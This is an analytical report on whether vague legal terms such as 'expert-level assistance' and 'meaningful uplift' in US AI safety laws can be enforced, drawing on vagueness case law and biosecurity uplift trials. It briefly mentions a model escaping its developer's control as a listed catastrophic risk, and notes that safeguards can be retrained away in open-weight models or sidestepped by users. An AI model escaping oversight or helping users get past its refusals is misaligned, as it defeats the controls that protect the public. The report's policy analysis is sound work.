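# Are legal standards for AI misuse "uplift" too vague to enforce?

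## The laws that use uplift terms and the legal tests they face

Uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task, compared with what they could do without the model. A chatbot that recites a textbook passage on how a disease spreads gives its user almost no uplift, because the user could find the same passage in a library. A model that coaches a beginner past the points where beginners usually fail may give a great deal, even if every fact it supplies is already published.

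Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have legislated for the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, and much of that legislation depends on uplift or something close to it. Lawmakers seldom express the level of uplift as a number. They instead use phrases such as "expert-level assistance" or "materially contribute", which this report calls qualitative uplift terms. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or an attorney general deciding whether to sue a developer, has to judge whether a particular system fits the phrase, and people disagree about whether these phrases are clear enough to apply. Under a constitutional doctrine called void for vagueness, American courts can strike down a law that is too unclear. EU law has a related principle, legal certainty.

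Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is fixed before anyone acts. A judge, jury or regulator settles the content of a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", when applying it to the facts. Most AI statutes contain both. They typically use a rule, based on the amount of computation used in training, to determine which models they cover, and a standard to define what matters about those models. Qualitative uplift terms are standards.

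### The wording of the enacted laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and has served as the pattern for the other states. Nearly all its safety duties refer to one defined term, "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, as archived in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of several listed kinds of conduct. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the listed conduct is "providing expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing one. The list also covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model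 commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). This exclusion would cover information found in a library book, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. The definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm.

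Under California's SB 53, a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon falls within the definition of catastrophic risk only if there is also a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a useful summary, wrongly lists mass casualties and expert-level assistance as separate alternatives, either of which would be a catastrophic risk by itself. The harm requirement narrows the law a good deal, and a court could check it by counting casualties. But the definition gives no figure for "expert-level", or for "material" or "materially", which it uses for the risk, the contribution and the exclusion.

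California's lawmakers told the state's Department of Technology to review some of the act's definitions every year. The department must consider whether a person can work out in advance whether the law covers them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A court would ask much the same questions in a vagueness case. But the review leaves out "expert-level assistance". It covers only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which already depend on numerical thresholds (10^26 training operations and, for large developers, $500 million in annual revenue).

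New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill. The June 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum classifies this clause as strict liability, which seems wrong because a ban on *unreasonable* risk is much closer to negligence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

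The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk (2026) says the final version will require developers to file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents from 1 January 2027. It does not list a ban on dangerous releases among their duties. New York also added a broad power for the state's Department of Financial Services to make regulations, as Davis Wright Tremaine note, so the department could presumably define terms more precisely than California did.

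Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) repeats California's definition almost word for word, including "expert-level assistance", "materially contribute", the casualty and damage figures and the exclusion for public information. Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, which start in 2028 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). From January 2027, the bill also bars large frontier developers from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That ban is not vague, because it depends only on whether the statement has been filed. Civil penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each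 later one, and only the state attorney general can seek them, according to a compliance sheet from the software vendor Carahsoft.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws now amount to a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate in all three states and across the country. If so, "expert-level assistance" is the most important qualitative uplift term in American law.

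An earlier federal text, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, came closer to describing uplift itself. It defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by their potential for "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This wording explicitly compares the barrier before and after the model. The order required developers of such models to report on their training and safety tests. Developers did not have to guess what "substantially" meant, because a compute threshold determined who had to report until the Commerce Department set technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In the European Union, the AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it ties to "high-impact capabilities" and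 not to uplift by name.

None of these enacted laws uses the phrase "meaningful uplift". SB 53 uses the word "meaningful", but to describe human oversight. The laws use similar phrases that mean different things. "Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, while "materially contribute" describes the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. Only "lowering the barrier" directly describes a difference between having the model and not having it, and that text is no longer in force. California makes this comparison indirectly, by excluding information that is already public.

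The phrase could still gain legal force without a legislature enacting it. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that defines the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capability. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that gives "meaningful uplift," it has a statutory duty to keep that promise. Because the company chose the vague words itself, it would be harder for it to argue that it lacked notice of what they required.

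### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has enacted nothing comparable, but several proposals have circulated. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a 269-page bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft keeps the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion but replaces "expert-level" with "assistance that is not publicly available". It also drops "materially contribute" and requires that the harm come about "as a result of" what the model does, which is ordinary causal language and arguably harder to satisfy. The draft would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that this provision drew immediate opposition from AI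 safety groups.

The frontier-safety part of that draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the same pair and four colleagues introduced on 23 July 2026. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) describes it as growing out of the broader framework. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes "assistance that is not publicly available" from the June draft, adds cyber weapons to the list, and brings back California's "materially contribute" and its exclusion for public information.

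Replacing "expert-level" with "not publicly available" makes the standard somewhat clearer, since one can search for whether information is public, but the new test is harder to apply to other kinds of assistance. When a model diagnoses a user's particular mistake, it gives help that didn't exist anywhere until the user asked for it. Read literally, "not publicly available" therefore covers almost all personalised help, however trivial. The bill then depends on "materially contribute" and "material risk" to exclude the trivial cases, so the difficulty becomes deciding what counts as "material".

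The consequences are also heavier than under any state law. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because "present or impending" describes the risk rather than the harm, a model that poses a catastrophic risk today seems to qualify however distant the harm may be.

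However, the section sets out detailed procedures for these orders. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but it lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on a new finding. Each order must identify the model, describe "with reasonable particularity" the conduct that creates the risk, and state what would end the restriction. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a final finding must apply them, but the section doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. A developer can demand a hearing within the department, where the Secretary carries the burden of proof, and can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who breaks one wilfully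 faces up to ten years in prison.

The bill also sets a broad standard for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed private assessor to judge whether its safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no figure or formula for weighing the two. It would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the same field, and the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The bill could therefore remove the term "expert-level assistance" from American law before any court has interpreted it.

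Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile leading talks on a Senate bill. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could contest such a decision in federal court. The senators had published no text as of 14 September 2026, so the bill's wording could not yet be assessed for vagueness.

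Federal proposals have also drawn complaints about undefined terms. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that one framework's evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions relied on the term "severe risk" "without a definition", and that a federal centre would work out the measurements later with the companies it would be measuring. The institute pointed to a cyber-incident reporting law that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident, which suggests that regulators may not fill such gaps quickly.

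### What depends on the words

American courts tolerate less vagueness in a law that carries criminal penalties or restricts speech than in ordinary economic regulation. It therefore makes more sense to group the texts above by their legal consequences than by their wording.

| Text | Words that set the level of help | What depends on them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | Duty to report | Revoked January 2025 |
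| California SB 53 | "expert-level assistance"; "materially contribute" | Duty to disclose and to follow one's own framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Closely tracks California | Duty to disclose and to follow one's own framework | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Duty to disclose, with audits from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Senate draft | No text published | Duty of care; government power to block release | In negotiation, September 2026 |
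| FRONTIER Act | "assistance that is not publicly available"; "materially contribute" | Disclosure; outside assessment; suspension orders | In House committee, September 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original | "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Ban on deployment | Replaced before taking effect |

Disclosure is the mildest consequence, and every state law now on the books relies on it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer unsure whether its model offers "expert-level" help can publish a description of its tests and explain where it drew the line. Disclosing more than the law requires takes little effort. The ban on materially false statements about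 catastrophic risk exempts those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Lawmakers added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to answer the bill's opponents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

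Disclosure laws still leave some uncertainty. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and California allows 15 days to do so. After a disaster, the developer's engineers may honestly disagree about whether the model "materially" contributed. An employee who wants whistleblower protection needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk endangers the public or that the company has broken its disclosure duties. But developers and employees are judging events or documents they can examine, and in most doubtful cases filing the report is the safe choice.

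A duty of care is harder to comply with, because a developer learns what care required only when a court or regulator rules on its conduct. The Senate draft would impose such a duty, but California's legislators did not. Their findings mention developers "taking due care", though the operative duties are to write, publish and report, and to follow what they have written.

A ban on release is the hardest case. To be sure of complying with a vague ban, a developer has to withhold a model that may be lawful, and the public loses the model's benefits along with its risks. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" critical harm. New York dropped its own ban in its 2026 amendments. Under a ban like New York's, the developer must decide before release whether its model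 crosses the line, and it is penalized if it guesses wrong. The federal FRONTIER Act would instead have an official order that a specific model not be released, and would penalize only those who defy the order. The developer would then know exactly what is forbidden, but it is still an open question how much discretion the official would have in choosing whom to order.

### The example statute and the tests it must pass

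Since no enacted law puts the question in its sharpest form, an invented one is useful:

> No developer shall release a model that gives meaningful uplift to a person seeking to make a biological weapon.

This sentence, the example statute, bans release based on a qualitative uplift term alone. It has none of the supports found in the real texts: a casualty figure, an exclusion for public information, or a regulator with power to explain it. It also lacks scienter, a requirement that the accused knew, or had reason to know, the facts that make the conduct unlawful, so a developer could break it in good faith. Because the example is so simple, it is easy to see anything a court might add to save it or a legislature might add to improve it.

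The vagueness doctrine comes from the guarantee of due process in the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. A law can fail it by denying fair notice, which means that people cannot work out beforehand what the law forbids. Courts usually ask whether a person of ordinary intelligence could do so, though they expect a specialised business to know its own field and take advice. Suppose a developer runs a trial in which beginners using its model get somewhat further through a harmless practice protocol than beginners with only a search engine. Under the example statute, it is unclear whether "somewhat further" is meaningful uplift. That alone does not make the statute unconstitutionally vague, since every law has borderline cases and courts do not require mathematical certainty. The challenger has to show that the statute gives no usable standard for distinguishing meaningful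 uplift from lesser help.

A law can also fail because it invites arbitrary enforcement, which the Supreme Court has called the more important part of the vagueness doctrine. Legislatures must give at least minimal guidelines to those who enforce a law, so that prosecutors and juries do not decide what it means case by case. If two companies obtain the same trial results and the attorney general sues only the one that has criticised the governor, the favouritism would be evident under a clear statute. Under the example statute, the attorney general can say that only that company's uplift was meaningful, and no one can prove otherwise.

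A challenger must also choose between a facial challenge, which attacks the law as written, and an as-applied challenge, which attacks its use against one party. If a facial challenge succeeds, no one can enforce the provision, whereas a successful as-applied challenge leaves it in force for others. The choice often decides the case, because courts generally do not let a party whose conduct the law clearly covers complain that it is vague for others. A developer whose model reliably led untrained people through making a pathogen would fail if it argued that "meaningful" is unclear in borderline cases, because its own uplift was meaningful on any reading. The developer with the ambiguous trial has a much better as-applied case, but it may have to wait for an enforcement action to bring it unless it can show a credible threat of one. A company that withholds its model to be safe may never get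 to court.

In the European Union the corresponding test is legal certainty, a general principle of EU law that binds EU institutions when they legislate and member states when they apply EU law. Rules must be clear and precise, and those subject to them must be able to foresee how they will apply, if necessary with professional advice. The requirement is stricter where a breach carries a fine. If the example statute were an EU regulation, a developer facing a fine under it would argue that it could not have foreseen how the authorities would interpret "meaningful". The outcome could depend largely on whether the authorities had published guidance before the model came out.

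## What the phrase "meaningful uplift" leaves undecided

The developer with the ambiguous trial has a larger problem than the word "meaningful", because the example statute gives no method for measuring uplift. Before anyone can say whether a release is lawful, someone has to settle five things:

- the comparison, meaning what the person would otherwise have used: no tools, the internet, or other AI models already available
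- the user, who might be a novice or a trained biologist
- the task, which might be writing a plan or doing the laboratory work
- the state of the model, with its safeguards on or off
- the size of effect that counts

Researchers who run these trials don't agree on the term either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because research communities use it for different questions and partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

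### One trial, several verdicts

Suppose a developer gives novices a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for one step in making a weapon. With the internet alone, 10% succeed. With an existing open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, 14% succeed. With the developer's new model, 15% succeed.

Users of the new model therefore succeed 1.5 times as often as people with only the internet, a gain of 5 percentage points. They succeed about 1.07 times as often as users of the existing model, a gain of 1 percentage point. All these figures come from the same trial, and the example statute gives no reason to prefer one over another.

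| Comparison | Smallest effect that counts as "meaningful" | Trial result | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 1.5 times the success rate | 1.5 times | Unlawful |
| Internet | Twice the success rate | 1.5 times | Lawful |
| Internet | 5 percentage points | 5 points | Unlawful |
| Internet | 10 percentage points | 5 points | Lawful |
| Existing open-weight model | Any of the above | 1.07 times; 1 point | Lawful |

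If uplift is measured against the internet, one percentage point can decide whether a model is lawful. The existing model scores 1.4 times and 4 points, which is lawful on every reading in the table, while the new model is one point better and unlawful on two of them. If uplift is measured against existing models, the law would hardly restrain anyone. Ten successive releases, each one point better than the last, would raise the success rate from 14% to 24% without any developer giving "meaningful" uplift. A comparison with no tools at all would be too strict. Presumably almost no novice would succeed without tools, so almost any useful model would be unlawful, and a good textbook would fail the same test.

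These verdicts also apply only to novices doing laboratory work with the safeguards in a particular state. Changing any of these conditions would require running a new trial, which could produce quite different numbers.

### The comparison in real trials

Most trials have compared a model with the internet. In early 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 biology students to write plans for creating and releasing a biological weapon. Half had only the internet, and half also had a version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger Amazon study that used the same comparison. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The study's 527 participants wrote attack plans with a search engine or an unreleased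 model, and some used first one and then the other.

Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, chose differently for its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic influenza virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model already available for download. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6. But the median in both groups was zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices.

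The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure how much either model helps beyond what the internet provides. The only support for the claim about both models is that nearly all participants did badly. The trial does offer some weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3. That is the comparison required under Reflection's own policy, which rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model makes no material difference relative to comparable open-weight models. But if a court read the example statute as requiring a comparison with the internet, the trial would give Reflection little help.

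### The user and the task

Two trials published in February 2026 gave opposite impressions of what models do for novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory, working without human guidance on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with access to leading AI models and the internet and 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference of one person.

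The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) by Zhang and colleagues, gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), infers from the two results that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds a similar pattern across company evaluations, with large uplift in finding information, substantial uplift in design work, and low and uncertain uplift over the whole path to a weapon.

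So a developer might conclude that releasing its model was unlawful if it tested only computer tasks, but lawful if it tested only laboratory work. The example statute concerns a person seeking to *make* a weapon, which is a reason to rely on laboratory tests. But planning is part of making a weapon, and help with one difficult step could be meaningful even to someone who fails at a later one. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

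*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed participants' notebooks and chat records and found that the difficulty of learning hands-on skill from a chatbot explains only part of the laboratory result. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, of whom 12 went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models, and the paper reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that a model released today gives novices no uplift in the laboratory.

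Studies also define "novice" differently. Reflection recruited people with no scientific education. Amazon's biology participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a biology degree, and most of those in the computer study had a scientific background and could program. Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners because they could not act on a model's instructions, and experts because they could plan an attack without help. Excluding experts suits a policy concerned with the creation of new attackers, but the example statute covers uplift to "a person", which includes experts.

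Experts may also get more out of the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomised controlled trial), written after the laboratory trial, urges researchers to start piloting designs for expert trials now. GovAI adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effects of AI outside them.

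### Safeguards on or off

A model's safeguards include training to refuse dangerous requests and separate filters, called classifiers, that block them. Participants in OpenAI's 2024 trial used a version of GPT-4 without the usual restrictions, and the laboratory trial ran with the safety classifiers switched off. These trials measure what a model can do, which may be more than an ordinary user can get from it. In the computer study, though, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

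Amazon's study shows that whether a model gives meaningful uplift can depend on the state in which it is tested. The unreleased model gave material uplift for radiological weapons under the study's criteria. Amazon then retrained it on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. The filter changes may be a complete defence if the example statute applies to the product that customers receive, but they are irrelevant if it applies to the model's underlying capability.

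The word "release" favours the second reading for a model that customers reach only through the company's servers. The word is harder to apply to an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing. Beam, an open-weight model, refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests in a biology benchmark, more than all but one of the 12 models that Reflection compared it with. A court would have to decide whether its developer released only the model that refuses, or also the retrained version that a competent user could make in an afternoon.

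### The size of the effect

OpenAI described the result of its 2024 study as "at most a mild uplift". The same data alarmed the psychologist Gary Marcus. The essay *Uplift* recounts that he focused on one task, formulating a pathogen, in which four of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4 and one of 25 succeeded without it, a fourfold increase, or 12 percentage points. With groups so small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time. But Marcus's main argument was that even one additional team able to build a pathogen as deadly as COVID would matter a great deal. On that view, a small effect can be meaningful because the harm is so large.

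Ratios usually sound more impressive than percentage points when few people succeed. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* criticizes the 4.16-fold figure from the computer study on these grounds, since accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17% and the novices still got most answers wrong. A legislator could reasonably care about either the ratio, which measures how much larger the pool of capable people becomes, or the 17%, which is how likely a novice is to get an answer right.

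Anthropic also reported ratios from its May 2025 trial. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, and people using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier studies. Each group had only eight to ten people, and the survey lists no significance test. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, so it evidently took the risk seriously, but another company could call the same ratio inconclusive.

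Amazon's researchers have written one of the most exact definitions so far. They call uplift "material" if the improvement on some measure is statistically significant at the 5% level, after correcting for testing many measures at once, and is at least 10% of the measure's range. It must meet both conditions when people write a plan from scratch and again when they revise an existing one. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the gain must be at least 10 points, so the 5-point gain in the invented trial would not qualify.

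Applying the test to four fields, Gupta and colleagues found material uplift, on Amazon's measures, only for radiological weapons. Yet expert reviewers rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in every field, from 19% of the biological sample to 69% of the chemical one. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction and still leave its user little better off than a search engine would. This matters because the laws now in force use the phrase "expert-level assistance" and do not mention uplift.

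Another approach would derive the threshold for uplift from the harm it could cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Someone who thinks a ban is justified only if a model at least doubles the risk could therefore read "meaningful" as fivefold, while someone who would ban a model for raising the risk by a tenth would set the threshold far lower.

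Even if a law set a numerical threshold, developers could still be unsure whether their model exceeded it. When Hong and colleagues pooled their laboratory tasks, they estimated that AI access multiplied success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A legal limit of 1.5 times would be clear, but this result is consistent with a model on either side of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 15% in the invented trial, the developer would need nearly 700 novices in each group, and almost 20,000 in each to detect the difference between 14% and 15%.

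### The wording of company thresholds

The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks determine when they add safeguards or hold a model back. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit group, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies set thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what would count as meaningful, and eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds.

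Stelling and colleagues faulted Amazon in particular because two of its thresholds depend on "material uplift", which its framework does not define. The test Amazon's researchers published the following July directly addresses that criticism and shows that a company can define the term. But the definition appears in a research paper, and Amazon could choose another for its next model.

The frameworks also differ on the comparison, as these examples show.

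| Company | Words that set the level | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic (May 2025; replaced February 2026) | "significantly" help; "greatly increases" ability | Other available tools |
| Amazon | "material uplift" | Other public research or tools |
| Meta | "uniquely enable" | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI |
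| Reflection AI | "material shift" | Comparable open-weight models |

OpenAI compares a new model with what people could use before capable chatbots were widely available, so a rival's release cannot make OpenAI's model look safer. Meta's baseline changes as new models reach the market. In the invented trial, OpenAI would compare the new model's 15% with something like the internet's 10%, while Meta could compare it with the existing model's 14%. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry, as happens in the example of ten successive releases.

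The companies agree more closely on which users to consider. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices with a basic technical background, Anthropic's 2025 policy gave someone with an undergraduate science degree as its example, and Amazon's refers to a "non-subject matter expert". Magic, a small company that builds coding models, also considers experts. Its threshold is met if a non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent with the model's help, or if an expert can make a new biological threat.

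Some companies use numbers when the subject is easier to measure. Magic's threshold for cyberattacks includes cutting the cost of finding new software flaws by "at least 10x", but its biological threshold has no such figure. Numerical thresholds can also be inconvenient for companies. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's limits.

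### Ambiguity and vagueness

The five gaps include more than one kind of defect. A phrase is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. A law that limits lorries to ten tons is ambiguous because the short ton, the long ton and the metric tonne are different weights, and the legislature can fix this by naming one. A phrase is vague if it has borderline cases even when everyone agrees on its meaning. A law against "heavy" lorries would still be vague if the legislature specified which ton to use.

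Most of the problems with "meaningful uplift" are ambiguities. The phrase leaves open whether the model is compared with the internet or an existing open-weight model, whether the task is to write a plan or complete a laboratory procedure, and whether the model's classifiers are on or off. A legislature could settle each of these in a sentence. It could also specify the user, although "novice" would have borderline cases of its own, such as a student halfway through a biology degree.

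The phrase is vague mainly about how large the effect must be. Even if a law specified that uplift means how much the model as released helps novices with laboratory work, compared with the internet, people could still disagree about whether a rise from 10% to 15% is meaningful. They would agree that a rise from 10% to 11% is not meaningful and that a rise from 10% to 60% is, but expertise would not tell them where the line falls between those. A numerical threshold would remove this vagueness, though the number would be somewhat arbitrary. People could still be uncertain about what a trial of 153 people has shown, but that is a problem of proof, which also arises under clear laws.

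The phrase "meaningful uplift" doesn't specify what a model should be compared with. Two careful developers with the same data could therefore be sure of opposite conclusions, even when neither result is borderline, because one compares its model with the internet and the other with its competitors. This problem is more serious than the phrase's critics might suppose, but it is also easier to fix, because a regulator could resolve most of it by specifying the comparison, without deciding exactly how much uplift is meaningful.

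California's SB 53 partly closes one of the five gaps. Its exclusion for public information does not cover information that only a chatbot supplies, which suggests that the baseline in the invented trial should be the internet's 10% rather than the existing model's 14%. But the exclusion applies only to information, and personalised help may have no public equivalent to compare it with. A developer could also bring the existing model back into the comparison by arguing that its own model does not "materially contribute" to a disaster if the attacker could have downloaded something nearly as good. Nothing in the exclusion clearly prevents that argument.

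## The case that undefined uplift terms are unconstitutionally vague

A developer challenging the example statute would probably start with the missing comparison, because the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma wage law for a very similar gap a century ago. The rest of the argument comes from later decisions, although the best known of them, on violent felonies, applies to uplift less well than it first appears to.

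### Laws that left a quantity open

In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that required state contractors to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages" in the locality. Each day of underpayment was a separate crime, punishable by a fine or three to six months in jail. The state's labour commissioner told a company building bridges near the town of Cleveland that the local rate was $3.60 a day, and that the $3.20 it paid some of its labourers was too low. But his own survey had found local employers paying from $3.00 to $4.05.

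The Court found a "double uncertainty" in the law. The current rate was a range of figures, and nothing indicated whether the legislature meant the bottom, the top or the average. It was also unclear where one locality ended and the next began. Courts can often save a badly worded law by working out what the legislature intended, but Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Court, thought that impossible here because any choice among the wage figures was as likely to defeat the law's purpose as to promote it. He wrote that a law is void if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

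"Meaningful uplift" has much the same defect. The invented trial found a gain over the internet and a much smaller gain over the existing open-weight model. Like the wages in the commissioner's survey, both figures are accurate, and the example statute gives no reason to prefer either. This is the challengers' best argument, and it would succeed even if everyone agreed on how large an effect counts as meaningful, because they would still disagree about which effect to measure.

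*Connally* also notes that the Court had upheld imprecise laws when their words had a technical meaning familiar to the people they governed or a settled meaning in the common law, or when the text or subject supplied "a standard of some sort". If developers shared a technical meaning of "uplift", the term in the example statute could take on that meaning, but they currently don't, as the different baselines in their frameworks show. If the industry settled on one way of running these trials, the challengers' argument would weaken without any change to the statute.

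Justices Holmes and Brandeis agreed with the result in *Connally* on the narrower ground that the company had not broken the law by any available measure. A modern court could likewise, without striking down the statute, rule for a developer whose model showed no gain on any comparison.

The word "meaningful" raises a separate objection, about degree. A wartime law that Congress re-enacted in 1919 punished anyone who charged "any unjust or unreasonable rate" for necessities, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co* (1921) that these words set no ascertainable standard of guilt. In *Connally*, the Court quoted with approval a lower court that had struck down a law requiring streetcar companies to run enough cars to carry passengers "without crowding", because one jury might think a car crowded and another might not. Everyone in these cases knew what to measure,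 the price of sugar or the number of people in a streetcar, but not where the lawful amount ended. A developer whose model raises the success rate from 10% to 15% is in the same position.

Taken alone, *Cohen Grocery* would imply that the many duties to act reasonably in American law are too vague to enforce, yet courts enforce them every day. Sutherland admitted that it was sometimes hard to state the difference between the laws the Court had upheld and those it had struck down.

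*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) adds the concern about arbitrary enforcement. California required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification when asked, which left officers to decide what qualified. The Supreme Court struck the law down mainly because it gave the police so much discretion.

An attorney general enforcing the example statute would have at least as much freedom as the officer. He could compare a disfavoured company's model with the internet and a favoured company's model with existing open-weight models, and cite respectable science for each choice.

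### An imagined crime and an unstated threshold

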